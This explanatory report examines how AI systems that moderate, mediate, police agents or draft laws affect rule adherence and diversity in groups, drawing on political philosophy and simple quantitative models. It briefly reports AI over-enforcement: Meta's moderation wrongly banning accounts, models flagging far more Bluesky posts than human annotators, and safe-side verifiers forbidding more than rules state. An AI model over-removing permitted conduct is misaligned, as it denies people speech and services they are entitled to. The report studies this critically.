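# Rule adherence and tolerated diversity when AI systems govern groups

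## What does it mean for an AI system to govern a group?

A governing system is an AI system that writes, interprets or enforces rules for a group, or that steers how the group makes decisions. AI systems have begun to do this work, which used to belong to moderators, chairpersons, inspectors and legislators. They remove posts from social networks, draft statements for discussion groups to sign, police other AI agents and write local laws. Many governing systems are built on large language models (LLMs), which read and write text, so their operators can give them rules in ordinary language.

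Human institutions apply their rules through many people, who interpret them somewhat differently and sometimes overlook violations. An AI system that governs a group can apply a single interpretation to everyone, including members who differ from the rest. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a social media platform that bans users who post explicit content, counts female nipples as explicit, and enforces the ban with an automated moderator. Most users never post anything the rule prohibits. People who share videos on self-examination for breast cancer or pictures of breastfeeding break it repeatedly, and some activists break it publicly and on purpose because they want it changed. These users can lose their accounts under a rule that doesn't affect most members.

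An AI system that governs a group may make its members more alike or quiet dissenters, depending partly on the job the system does. The answer also depends on how one defines "strict" and "diverse", because each word covers several things, and one can increase while another decreases.

### Four governing roles

The most familiar example is an AI that moderates posts. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a model that takes a policy in the developer's own words and a piece of user content, and determines how the policy applies to the content. Older classifiers learned a policy from many examples and had to be retrained when the policy changed. With the newer kind, a platform can forbid something new by adding a sentence to the policy. Meta already uses AI to moderate on a vast scale, and its systems have deleted Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake, as Constantin reported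 in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (2026).

An AI system that mediates a discussion can influence a group without banning anything. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which its makers described in *Science* in 2024, collects a written opinion from each member of a small group, drafts statements that the group might endorse, and revises the favourite after the members have criticised it. It influences the group by choosing which views to include and how to word them. A view left out of the draft loses even if nobody has broken a rule or been penalised.

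Moltbook, a Reddit-like network that opened in late January 2026 and admits humans only as observers, is an example of an AI system enforcing rules among AI agents. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, said he had handed the site to his own bot, Clawd Clawderberg, which was to make announcements, welcome new agents and moderate the conversation, according to Desmarais (2026), in *AI bots now have their own social media site*. The bot may not have moderated well. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* found plenty of spam and manipulation by cryptocurrency promoters, and noted that nobody could tell from a given post whether a human was steering the agent. Other agents also did some of the policing. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found that agents that posted risky instructions were more likely than others to draw replies reminding them of a norm, though it is unclear whether those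 replies changed anyone's behavior. This finding fits less neatly with *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026), which says a population of agents becomes a society only once a platform imposes shared rules on it, because some of Moltbook's order seems to have come from the agents themselves.

An AI system can write a group's rules without ever interacting with the people who live under them. In December 2025 the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, a city of about 20,000, gave ChatGPT data-center regulations that another county was discussing and asked for a Kingsland version. Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026) established from the manager's chat history that the chatbot wrote and edited most of the resulting ordinance, which the city council passed 3–0 less than three months later. One council member praised the drafting without knowing its source. ProPublica reported,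 from department records and interviews with six staff members, that the US Department of Transportation also plans to use AI to write federal regulations.

### Norms, constitutions and sanctions

A norm is a standard of conduct, written or unwritten, that members of a group expect one another to follow. Baronchelli (2024), in *Shaping new norms for AI*, also uses the word for both regulations and conventions, and traces norms to three origins. Formal authorities such as governments set norms and can enforce them. Informal institutions such as universities and journals propose norms but can punish violations only within the institution. A university, for example, can sanction a student but cannot keep that student from enrolling elsewhere. Other norms, such as the handshake, emerge as people try to coordinate with their neighbours. The power of a platform's AI moderator is limited in the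 same way as a university's, at least as long as users have somewhere else to go.

A constitution is a written set of general rules, in ordinary language, that a governing system applies or that AI agents receive as instructions. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar, Saito and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which six LLM agents receive a constitution in their prompt, the text an LLM works from. Each rule has a short name, guidance in plain words and a priority level, and when several rules apply, the agent should follow the one with the highest priority. Every ten turns an "Overseer" eliminates the agent that has contributed least to the common projects, regardless of who has broken a rule. Nobody enforces the constitution, so adherence depends on the agents' tendency to follow instructions.

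Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, sets much stricter requirements. A constitution for the agents that run a building must bind every agent regardless of who built it, control how lesser rules change, be harder to amend than those rules, and have an enforcer separate from the agents it binds. Ghoroghi distinguishes this from Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of shaping a single model's tendencies by training it to criticise and revise its own answers against written principles. A constitution in Ghoroghi's sense determines what a mixed population of agents may do, whatever their tendencies. The distinction matters for diversity because copies of one trained model share tendencies before any rule is applied to them.

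A sanction is a penalty that follows a breach, and computer scientists often model it as a fine, as in *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018). The alternative is regimentation, which makes the breach impossible. For example, a railway can have inspectors fine people who travel without paying, or it can install turnstiles too tall to climb over.

Ghoroghi works through an imaginary case that uses both. On a summer afternoon, an office building receives a request from the electricity grid to cut its demand by 120 kW for two hours. The software agent that operates the building offers 150 kW, because a larger cut earns more, and proposes to let the rooms warm up. A program called the verifier checks every agent's commands before they reach the machinery. It predicts that the top floor will reach 27.5 degrees, give or take one degree, so it uses 28.5 as the worst case. The building's constitution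 sets an absolute ceiling of 28 degrees, so the verifier blocks the command. The plan also breaks a lower comfort limit, which the tenants' agent has some power to relax. Within half a minute, the operator's agent submits a milder plan that delivers 120 kW with a worst case of 27.9 degrees, and the verifier allows it. The building's carbon budget is enforced less strictly. One afternoon's emissions are small and hard to forecast, so the agents' emissions are audited later against the meters, and persistent offenders lose reputation and eventually access.

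The verifier's uncertainty counts against the agent here. A ceiling of 28 degrees with a one-degree margin is in practice a ceiling of 27. An enforcer that errs on the safe side when it is unsure forbids more than the rule as written. The same should hold for a content moderator that removes anything that might be a breach.

Ghoroghi's case for regimentation is strongest where harm is immediate, falls on people who cannot renegotiate, and can be detected in time to stop it. A fine would have charged for the occupants' hour of overheating without preventing it. But regimentation reduces the agents' autonomy, a drawback that *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) also notes, and it makes no exception for cases like the driver in *Governing Governance* (2017) who has to speed in an emergency. Slavkovik and colleagues add that operators of digital environments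 are tempted to regiment because blocking an action is much easier in software than in the street. When they do, nobody can protest against a rule by breaking it, and the operator never sees the breaches that might have shown that the rule was bad.

### What makes a regime strict

The term "rule adherence" conflates the breadth of the rules with the strictness of their enforcement. Breadth is the number of kinds of conduct the rules forbid. Strictness depends on the chance of detection, the severity of the sanction, the room for exceptions and the chance of a successful appeal.

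Slavkovik and colleagues build this separation into an automated enforcer, which keeps the norms in one component and the enforcement policy in another. If a driverless taxi breaks the speed limit because its passenger is in a medical emergency, the system records a breach, checks the justification, and waives the fine. The speed limit itself doesn't change. A regime that instead rewrote the limit for every hard case would end up with a different rule, and would no longer record how often people had reason to break the old one.

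The average cost of breaking a rule is the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. A fine of 10 euros with an even chance of detection costs an offender 5 euros on average, and so does a fine of 100 euros with a one in twenty chance. AI mainly changes the chance of detection, since software can read every post where human moderators could read only some. If detection becomes nearly certain while the rule and the 100-euro fine stay the same, the average cost of a breach rises about twentyfold. Penalties that made sense when few offenders were caught may be far too heavy once nearly all are. Slavkovik and colleagues illustrate the harm of excessive penalties with a deliberately absurd example, in which a society executes people for walking on the grass and so damages the order that its norms should serve.

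Appeals matter because enforcers make mistakes. A false positive occurs when the enforcer treats permitted conduct as a breach, and repeated false positives extend a rule beyond its text. A working appeals process counteracts this, at least for members patient enough to use it. In Ghoroghi's building, an agent whose plan is refused can revise and resubmit it within seconds, or contest the refusal before human auditors, who see the verifier's record of past errors and can award compensation. Slavkovik and colleagues assume for now that the institution is infallible and leave contestation to future work, which is a large gap in a design meant to distinguish protesters from cheats.

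A group with three prohibitions and near-certain penalties may leave its members freer to differ than a group with three hundred prohibitions and sporadic enforcement. Comparisons between "strict" and "lenient" systems are therefore hard to interpret unless their rules cover the same range of behavior.

### Which diversity, and how to measure it

Diversity needs the same treatment.

| Kind of diversity | What differs | Usual evidence |
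|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | What members do | The mix of actions, for the group and for each member |
| Expressed opinion | What members say where others can hear | The spread of public statements or open votes |
| Held opinion | What members think | The spread of answers to a private questionnaire |
| Group outcome | What groups decide or produce | The minority's weight in a group text; variety across groups |

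Members who fear a ban may stop saying what they think without changing their minds, so that expressed opinion narrows but held opinion does not. A private questionnaire can reveal the difference if people trust it to be private. It is less clear what it means for an LLM agent to hold an opinion, and the nearest equivalent may be the answer it gives when no other agent can see it. Outcomes can also converge while the members stay just as varied. If many towns ask the same chatbot for an ordinance, the members of each council may disagree widely and still pass much the same text as other towns. Baronchelli saw a similar risk among human institutions, which tend to copy whichever of them acted first or has the most prestige.

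Dissent, unlike deviation, is open disagreement with a rule, a decision or the majority, expressed through speech or deliberate breach. A user who obeys the nudity rule but campaigns against it is dissenting, while a driverless taxi that secretly speeds on an empty road is only deviating from the norm. Slavkovik and colleagues distinguish four types of deliberate breach, of which only civil disobedience is an attempt to change the rule. An enforcer that identifies dissenters by counting breaches will therefore miss some and mistake many ordinary cheats for dissenters. This difference matters because a committed minority can overturn a norm, while scattered people who break a rule in secret do not. Baronchelli cites experiments in which the tipping point was about 25 per cent of a population, and models in which it was lower.

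For behaviour, a common measure is Shannon entropy, which shows how evenly a group's actions spread over the possible kinds:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of actions that fall into one kind, and the sum runs over all the kinds. If four behaviours are equally common, each has p = 0.25. The base-2 logarithm of 0.25 is −2, so each behaviour contributes 0.5 bits and H is 2 bits. If one behaviour instead makes up 97 per cent of actions and the other three 1 per cent each, the common one contributes about 0.04 bits and each rare one about 0.07, so H is about 0.24 bits. If everybody always does the same thing, H is zero. Raising 2 to the power of H gives an effective number of behaviours, which is 4 in the even group and about 1.2 in the lopsided one.

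Entropy depends heavily on how the researcher sorts the actions. Kumar and colleagues report that social actions, mostly communication, made up 0.9 per cent of what their agents did under the best constitution they found, compared with 62.2 per cent under a wordier form of coordination. With only two categories, social and other, entropy falls from about 0.96 bits to 0.07. Dividing the "other" actions more finely might show a smaller fall, or even a rise. Entropy also doesn't measure what the actions are, so a group split evenly between helping and stealing scores the same as one split evenly between fishing and farming.

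A more serious weakness is that a group-wide mix of actions does not show whether the members differ from one another. A group of four members who each divide their time equally among four tasks has an entropy of 2 bits, and so does a group of four specialists who each do a different task all day. Subtracting the average entropy of the members' own actions from the group's entropy distinguishes the two groups. The first then scores 2 − 2 = 0, and the specialists score 2 − 0 = 2.

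When a mediator writes a text on a group's behalf, researchers can estimate how much weight the text gives the minority. Software first converts each member's opinion and the group text into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The researchers then find the non-negative weights, adding up to 1, that bring a weighted average of the members' embeddings closest to the embedding of the group text. The minority's share is the sum of its members' weights. In a group of five with one dissenter, a share of 20 per cent would match the head count, 5 per cent would mean that the text nearly left out the dissenter's view, and 35 per cent would mean that it favoured that view.

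Proportion to head count is only a reference point, and a minority that bears most of the burden of a decision might reasonably claim more. The estimate can also easily be misleading. A text that mentions the minority's argument to reject it can be close to that argument in an embedding, and a text vague enough to resemble every opinion equally can score as proportional without committing the group to anything the dissenter wanted.

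## Why should a governed group keep its differences?

A group can become more alike without losing anything worth keeping. When all drivers stop at red lights, their behaviour is less diverse than if some didn't, but no one considers this a loss. Anyone who calls a fall in diversity harmful therefore needs to explain what the differences were good for. Pluralism is the view that people reasonably hold different and conflicting values, and that institutions should leave room for this. Pluralists disagree about why institutions should do so, and therefore about which losses of diversity matter.

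### Dissent, mistakes and conflicting goods

The best-known argument for protecting dissent is John Stuart Mill's in *On Liberty* (1859). Nobody is infallible, so an opinion that an authority silences may be true. If it is mostly false, it may still contain part of the truth, because prevailing opinions are rarely the whole truth and only a clash with opposing opinions can supply the rest. If the prevailing opinion is entirely right, people who never hear anyone contest it will hold it as a prejudice and slowly forget what it means. Mill concludes that authorities should silence no opinion for being wrong, and his argument holds even if dissenters are usually wrong.

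Mill saw that this seems to require some people to remain in error so that the rest can appreciate the truth, but he denied that it does. He expected more questions to be settled as knowledge improved, and he welcomed that, although he wanted teachers to invent some substitute for the missing opponents. So he did not consider a fall in the diversity of opinion harmful in itself. He objected to unity of opinion "unless resulting from the fullest and freest comparison of opposite opinions". A questionnaire can show that a group's views have converged, but applying Mill's test also requires knowing whether the losing side was free to speak.

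Mill's weakest premise is that the clash of opinions helps. He admitted that free discussion often makes partisans more sectarian, but hoped it would benefit calmer bystanders who listen to both sides. How many of them a group has is an empirical question, and an AI system that chooses what each member reads could change that number.

Mill extended the argument about opinions to ways of life, which he called "experiments of living". A custom may rest on narrow experience or on a wrong lesson drawn from it, or it may suit most people but not a particular person. Someone who follows even a good custom only because it is the custom does not develop their own judgement. Mill imagined machines that could build houses, fight battles and try legal cases, and thought it would be a considerable loss to exchange even the imperfect people of his day for them. By the same reasoning, a group that an AI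 governed flawlessly would still lose something if its members stopped choosing for themselves.

Mill accepted some limits on speech. He thought a newspaper should be free to print that corn-dealers starve the poor, but that the police may stop a man from shouting it to an angry mob outside a corn-dealer's house. He was more suspicious of rules about manners. He observed that people take offence whenever an attack on their opinion is effective, and that they mostly demand restraint from critics of the prevailing view. A rule against incivility may therefore look narrow and neutral yet mainly restrict dissenters.

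Isaiah Berlin doubted that many people wanted as much liberty as Mill did. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), he wrote that most of humanity has usually been willing to trade it for security, status or prosperity. He defended pluralism instead on the ground that people have many goals, some of which conflict in principle, and no common scale ranks them all. Anyone who chooses between liberty and equality, or between justice and generosity, gives up something of real value even when the choice is correct. No formula can therefore reconcile everything people want, and rulers who think they have found one will feel entitled to do almost anything to impose it. Berlin concludes that people need an area in which they make such choices themselves.

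Fixed priority levels in an AI constitution, like those in Kumar and colleagues' simulation, can work for six agents with common projects. Berlin would say that such a ranking for a human community treats moral decision as something that "a slide rule could, in principle, perform".

Berlin's premises don't obviously lead to liberty. If liberty is one value among many, and no scale ranks them, a government might equally well choose order. Berlin conceded that liberty does not always come first, and he approved of compulsory schooling although it restricts freedom. His argument still supports a claim to some minimum area of choice and a demand for honesty about what is sacrificed. A follower of Berlin should worry when a rule eliminates a way of life and the rule-makers believe that nothing of value has been lost. An enforcer that records only the breaches it prevented would give them no reason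 to think otherwise.

### Can people share rules without sharing reasons?

Groups with lasting differences still need some common rules, and John Rawls asked how people with irreconcilable outlooks could accept the same ones. *Political Liberalism* (1993) starts from the burdens of judgement, Rawls's term for the causes of disagreement between people who are all reasoning properly, such as the different weights they give to different kinds of evidence and value. Because of these burdens, free institutions produce lasting disagreement about religion and morality, which Rawls calls the fact of reasonable pluralism. His other main premise is that reasonable people will offer one another fair terms and keep to them if others do, even when they could gain by cheating. Such people would not base their society's fundamental rules on a doctrine that their fellow citizens can reasonably reject.

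Rawls concludes that the fundamental rules should have the support of an "overlapping consensus", in which each group accepts them for reasons drawn from its own outlook. A believer might support freedom of worship because forced faith is worthless, and an atheist because the state should stay out of religion. Rawls intends this to be more stable than a truce, which each side would abandon once it became strong enough to win.

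In his 1994 review of John Rawls's *Political Liberalism*, Michael Sandel objected that reasonable people also disagree about justice, including taxes, hate speech, immigration and capital punishment. If reasonable disagreement stops the state from acting on one view of the good life, it ought to stop the state from acting on one view of justice too. A defender of Rawls can reply that these are mostly disputes about how to apply shared principles. That reply works for hate speech, where both sides profess to value free expression, but it works badly for taxes, since a libertarian and an egalitarian disagree about the principles themselves. *Reasonable pluralism and the domain of the political* similarly argues that free reasoning leads to agreement on only a few, highly abstract political questions.

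Sandel also argues that setting a moral question aside can amount to answering it. In 1858 Stephen Douglas wanted the American government to stay neutral on slavery and let each territory decide. Abraham Lincoln replied that only someone who saw nothing wrong in slavery could be indifferent to the result. A platform would face the same difficulty if it told its AI moderator to take no side between two groups when one denied the other's basic rights.

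On Rawls's account, the loss of a doctrine is harmful only when the rules drive out a reasonable outlook or take away its followers' basic liberties. He thought doctrines that reject constitutional democracy threaten it, but he wanted the same principles of justice to determine how far to tolerate them, based on the conduct those principles permit.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein asked for shallower agreement than Rawls did. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), he observed that people often accept a ruling or a rule while disagreeing about the theory behind it. One voter wants to protect an endangered species because it might yield medicines, another because God made it, and a third because she thinks every species has a right to exist. All three can support the same law. Courts and legislatures have to settle cases with limited time and no shared theory, so Sunstein thought they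 should often leave the deepest reasons unstated. The losing side then loses the case without being officially told that its whole outlook is mistaken. He would be troubled by an authority that made people profess the same reasons when it only needed them to act the same way.

Sunstein accepted that shallow agreement can keep injustice from being scrutinised. It also causes problems when an AI enforces the rules. Suppose a forum bans harassment and its members have five different reasons for the ban. The rule alone doesn't settle whether someone who criticises the same official every day is harassing them. A human moderator might ask members what they think, but an LLM will probably apply the understanding of harassment it acquired in training. The forum then ends up enforcing one theory of harassment that nobody voted for.

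The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe holds that conflicts between values have no rational solution and that power shapes every social order, including the identities of the people in it. In her view, any consensus is therefore a temporary victory that excludes somebody. Presenting it as the result of impartial reasoning makes the exclusion worse, because the people left out then seem to oppose reason itself. Mouffe wants institutions to keep conflict open and turn enemies into adversaries, who fight each other's ideas but accept each other's right to defend them. She calls this agonism. The Habermas Machine is named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher whose ideal of rational consensus she mainly argues against.

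Mouffe has to draw a boundary too. Her adversaries share a commitment to liberty and equality but fight over what the words mean, so people who reject both are outside. She grants this and asks only that everyone recognise the boundary as a political decision. Her position is therefore closer to her opponents' than her rhetoric suggests, and *Integrating Agonism with Deliberation* (Knops, 2012) argues that the two approaches can be reconciled. Her distinctive concern is that organised alternatives may disappear. She would count it as a serious loss if members had no rival position to rally behind, even if they gave very varied answers to a private questionnaire.

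### Leaving instead of arguing

The differences discussed so far have been within one group. Chandran Kukathas, in *The liberal archipelago* (2003), makes freedom of association the fundamental principle of a free society, which shifts the focus to differences between groups. He argues that nobody should have to live against their conscience, and that people generally follow their conscience together with others who share it. The state should therefore let associations set their own rules and enforce them on members, who may leave if they don't wish to comply. Norton (2021), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, points out that freedom of association, unlike freedom of speech, is valuable even to people with no interest in freedom.

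The entropy of ways of life depends on whether it is measured across a society or within each community. If a society has four communities of equal size, each with its own way of life and a strict ban on the other three, entropy is 2 bits across the society and zero within each community. Kukathas can accept this as long as people can move, whereas Mill would see four communities in which nobody experiments. If one community's way of life then spread by force to the other three, entropy across the society would also fall to zero, and both men would object.

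Critics say Kukathas relies too much on people's freedom to leave a group. Baccarini and Perhat (2021), in *Living According to Conscience*, share his aim of protecting conscience but argue that his theory doesn't protect it adequately. Macedo, in *Diversity Within the Bounds of Justice*, objects that it gives public authorities very little say in children's education. The two complaints are connected because a child cannot leave, and an adult whose schooling prepared her for only one community may have nowhere else to go.

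William Galston tries to repair this. According to a review of his *Liberal Pluralism* (2002), he lets groups be illiberal internally but requires them to give members an effective right to leave, not just a formal one. Conflicting values justify people in choosing a strict life for themselves, but not in forcing others to join them or stopping those who have lost the faith from leaving. In a later book, *The Practice of Liberal Pluralism*, Galston adds that authority has several sources, including parents, churches, associations and the state, and that none should dominate every sphere of life.

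Liberals disagree more generally about whether the freedom to leave a group is enough. Weinstock's *Value Pluralism, Autonomy and Toleration* contrasts those who value autonomy above all with those who value toleration. The first camp wants the state to protect "internal minorities", such as women whose community limits their education and careers. The second tends to see no wrong for the state to correct as long as members can leave.

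For exit from a social network to be effective, users would need to be able to leave without losing their friends, customers or archive, and they would need somewhere different to go. If most networks used the same moderation model with its default policy, a user banned from one would find much the same rules on the others. Kukathas and Galston could therefore tolerate a strict AI moderator on a single platform more easily than a mild one on all of them.

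### The case for firm general rules

Strict enforcement can be compatible with diversity. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that general rules, known in advance and predictably applied, allow people to live differently. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he contrasted the Highway Code, which constrains every driver but lets each choose a destination, with orders telling people where to drive.

Hayek argued that each person knows things about their own circumstances and aims that no central authority could collect, so people do best when they can make their own plans. To plan, they must be able to foresee when the authority will use force against them. They can do this under general rules that apply to everyone, including officials, but not under case-by-case discretion. Hayek concluded that the state should use coercion only to enforce such rules. He would therefore limit the breadth of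 enforcement but make it highly certain. In his view, a loss of differences is harmful when it happens because authorities direct people towards particular ends, or because unpredictable enforcement makes people abandon plans that the rules allow. An AI that published its policy and treated similar cases alike could serve this ideal better than thousands of moderators with different habits.

A general rule can still be oppressive. The nudity ban that Slavkovik and colleagues discuss is general, public and easy to apply consistently, yet it severely restricts a few users. Hayek admitted in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) that general rules could restrict liberty severely, but he thought this unlikely, chiefly because those who make and apply the rules must also live under them. That safeguard is weak when software enforces the rules. An AI moderator doesn't post photographs of its own,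 and the executives who approve its policy may never post anything the policy covers.

Karl Popper worried about the opposite danger, that a society might permit too much. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he argued that unlimited tolerance destroys itself because intolerant people will use it to abolish tolerance, so a tolerant society should keep the right to suppress them. But he thought suppression would be very unwise while argument and public opinion could hold intolerant doctrines in check. He reserved force for movements that refuse to argue and teach their followers to answer arguments with violence.

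It is hard to decide who counts as intolerant, because a government can describe almost any stubborn opposition that way. Popper's conditions help because they mostly concern what a movement does, as do Mill's example of the mob and Rawls's principles of justice. An enforcer that identifies intolerance by vocabulary would satisfy none of them, and would also catch people who quote intolerant speech to condemn it. Popper would consider it a loss to suppress a movement that was still willing to argue, but not to end one that ruled by intimidation.

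### Should AI have one set of values?

AI researchers have reopened this argument by asking a new question: whose values should an AI system act on? Some hope for an answer that everyone would accept on reflection. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that AI should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, trace such hopes to what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence. This is the assumption that rational agents with enough time, information and freedom from bias would arrive at the same beliefs and values.

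They compare convergence to Euclid's parallel axiom, which geometers can replace and still have a consistent geometry. They don't claim to have refuted convergence, but they regard it as optional and doubtful, because many disagreements survive education, information and time to think. Societies stay together anyway through courts, conventions, property rules and traffic laws, which people can obey while continuing to disagree. Trying to build one correct set of values into AI would treat everyone with other values as mistaken, and could provoke resistance. They conclude that AI should behave in the way appropriate to the community it is working in.

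Four design principles follow: AI systems should have rich information about their setting, communities should be able to customise the norms of the systems they use, the systems should keep learning from approval and disapproval, and many overlapping authorities should govern them. In this view, a single standard makes AI systems bland, because a developer who doesn't know whether a model will be used in a library or a casino has to make it behave suitably for the library. Leibo and colleagues can accept uniform conduct at a junction, where drivers share a rule and keep their values. They would consider it harmful for one community's standard to displace the norms of all the others.

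Their proposal has drawbacks that they only partly acknowledge. A system needs a great deal of personal data to know each user's region, role, culture and current situation, so they ask for strong privacy protection. But if the same system also enforces rules, members may become cautious even when their data is well protected. Customisation by "the community" can also mean customisation by whoever dominates it, which again raises the problem of internal minorities.

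Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, think this kind of pluralism goes too far. They argue that many widely held values do harm, and that an AI that adapts to them gives people fluent advice and ready-made forms for following bad customs. They want minimum standards that local custom cannot override. In their view, an AI should aim at competence, within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. As long as those standards are met, they think language, formality and dietary defaults should follow the user, and so should advice on matters such as family duty versus independence, where no external test shows one side to be right. They would consider it a loss if those differences disappeared, but not if bribery did.

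The evidence is uneven. About nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that people commonly get jobs through *wasta*, or personal connections. That shows how common they think the practice is, but many of them may hate it. The stronger evidence is that fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said taking a bribe in the course of one's duties was never justifiable.

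The obvious objection is that the floor is a product of one culture. Kazeev and Phan grant that their defence belongs to a tradition, but say that each part of the floor can be checked against something other than popularity. Accuracy can be checked against facts, competence against results, honesty against the system's own internal probabilities, and lawfulness against whether rules are applied predictably. This is a good answer for vaccine safety but is less convincing for some of their own examples. They cite estimates that about 80 per cent of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, and they want AI not to endorse it. Yet corporal punishment at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions, and an AI could describe it accurately and honestly, so only competence could rule it out, on the grounds that it harms children. They concede that choosing which outcomes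 count can itself be a value judgement. Their floor seems to need a principle about protecting children that they haven't included.

The two camps are closer in practice than their papers' titles suggest. Leibo and colleagues would let the provider of a base model keep fundamental safety guardrails beneath the local variations. Kazeev and Phan would publish each version of the minimum common rules and let affected communities challenge it. They still disagree about what justifies a common rule, and so about whether the rule or local custom should give way when the two conflict. If an employer asks an AI for help hiring a cousin over better candidates, and everyone in town hires that way, Kazeev and Phan want the AI to refuse. Leibo and colleagues' principles would let the town shape the answer within "broader societal constraints", so the answer would depend largely on who set those constraints.

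Both papers are mainly about how an AI system should behave, a narrower question than how it should make others behave. An assistant that declines to draft the cousin's contract leaves the employer free to write it themselves. A governing system with the same floor could block the appointment, report it or fine the employer. Someone might reasonably accept the floor as a limit on what AI will help with but reject it as a set of rules for AI to enforce.

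## Must stricter enforcement make a group more alike?

Stricter enforcement usually reduces the conduct that the rules forbid. Whether it also makes a group more alike in other ways depends on the enforcer's mistakes, how members react to them, and whether members can go elsewhere. Stricter enforcement can also protect people who would otherwise keep quiet, so it can leave a group either more or less alike overall. The worked examples below use invented numbers to illustrate how each mechanism operates, not to estimate its size on any real platform.

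### What removal takes away

Stricter enforcement makes a group more alike most directly by removing content, but the breadth of the rules matters more to this effect than their strictness. Suppose a forum has ten equally common kinds of post. If it bans one kind and removes four-fifths of those posts, the effective number of kinds falls from 10 to about 9.5, and removing the rest lowers it to 9. If it bans six kinds, removing four-fifths of those posts leaves an effective number of about 7.5, and removing all of them leaves 4. Moving from four-fifths to full removal therefore lowers the effective number by about 0.5 under the narrow ban and 3.5 under the broad one.

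Removing forbidden conduct can also raise diversity if that conduct crowds out everything else. If spam makes up 70 per cent of posts and three other kinds make up 10 per cent each, the effective number of kinds is about 2.6. Deleting all the spam raises it to 3.

A long policy can forbid less in practice than a short one. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested AI models on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. Models given only short descriptions of the forbidden categories flagged far more posts than human annotators did. Adding detailed rules, with exceptions, roughly halved the number of posts they flagged.

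In *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2024) estimated how removal alone would change political discussion. They scored 5 million American political tweets for toxicity, deleted those above a threshold, and compared the tweets' embeddings before and after. Using a threshold of 0.8 deleted 3 per cent of the tweets but distorted the discussion about as much as deleting 4 of its 67 topics at random. The remaining tweets were more alike in meaning, which did not happen when the same number were deleted at random. Lower thresholds, which treat milder tweets as breaches, distorted the discussion more. The filter disproportionately deleted tweets about racism and the Black Lives Matter movement.

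Part of that loss is just insults, which a platform may want to remove. When Habibi and colleagues had an LLM rewrite the toxic tweets politely instead of deleting them, the distortion was smaller, so some of the tweets probably contained a point worth keeping. But the rewrites didn't always preserve it. One turned an attack on Muhammad into the observation that people have described him in various ways. The simulation also assumes that nobody changes their behaviour in response to moderation.

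### Unequal error and the decision to keep quiet

An enforcer that makes more mistakes about one group than another can reduce diversity even if the rule is neutral. Suppose members write 10,000 posts in a majority dialect and 1,000 in a minority dialect, and 2 per cent of each break the rules. An AI moderator catches 90 per cent of violations in both dialects. It wrongly removes 1 per cent of permitted posts in the majority dialect but 3 per cent in the minority dialect, because it understands that dialect less well.

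| | Majority dialect | Minority dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Violations removed | 180 | 18 |
| Permitted posts removed | 98 | about 29 |
| Share of removals that are correct | about 65% | about 38% |

The moderator leaves up 97 per cent of permitted minority posts, but most of the minority posts it removes are also permitted, because permitted posts outnumber violations by 49 to 1. Suppose the operator tells the moderator to remove posts when it is less sure, so that it catches 95 per cent of violations but its false-positive rates double. Only about 24 per cent of its minority removals would then be correct. Moderators can also make the opposite error, and *Lost in Moderation* (2025) warns of the harm when they miss hate speech aimed at LGBTQIA+ people.

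At the original settings, these removals lower the minority dialect's share of posts only from 9.1 to 8.9 per cent. Larger effects have to come from how people react.

A chilling effect occurs when members hold back permitted conduct because they fear being punished by mistake. In a simple model, a member speaks if the benefit of speaking exceeds the chance of a wrongful sanction multiplied by the harm it would do. Suppose the benefit is 1 and the harm is 40, because losing an account matters far more to a member than making one post. The member speaks when the risk is 1 per cent, since the expected loss is 0.4, but keeps quiet when the risk is 3 per cent and the expected loss rises to 1.2.

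In this model, diversity doesn't fall steadily as the penalty gets harsher. If a wrongful sanction carries a penalty below about 33, both members speak. Between 33 and 100, only the minority member falls silent, so the balance between the two dialects is worst in this range. Above 100, both members fall silent.

Real people differ in how much they value speaking. If the benefits of the posts they want to write range evenly from 0 to 2, a loss of 40 deters 20 per cent of permitted majority posts and 60 per cent of permitted minority posts. The minority dialect's share of permitted posts then falls from 9.1 to 4.8 per cent, a much bigger change than removal caused.

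The legal scholar Jonathon Penney doubts that people calculate like this. In *Understanding Chilling Effects* (2022), he argues that when people are uncertain, they follow the social norm of the setting, sometimes by falling silent but more often by saying something more conventional. If he is right, a platform that looked for chilling effects by counting posts would miss most of them, because members would post as often as before but sound more alike. Penney expanded the theory in his book *Chilling Effects* (2025).

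In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship*, Penney said he found a chilling effect when he compared Wikipedia traffic before and after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American government surveillance in 2013. Other researchers found one in Google searches for sensitive terms. Penney and Danielle Citron later found a similar pattern after the US Supreme Court's *Dobbs* decision ended the constitutional right to abortion. These studies show large numbers of people changing what they read, without relying on self-reports. But they concern surveillance and criminal law, and in a before-and-after comparison, other effects of a big news story can be mistaken for fear.

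Penney names four factors that strengthen a chilling effect: observation, uncertainty, a threat aimed at a particular person, and the power of whoever makes the threat. An AI enforcer that reads everything increases observation, but it may reduce uncertainty if it also applies published rules consistently. His theory therefore doesn't clearly predict that people will fear an AI enforcer more than a human moderator.

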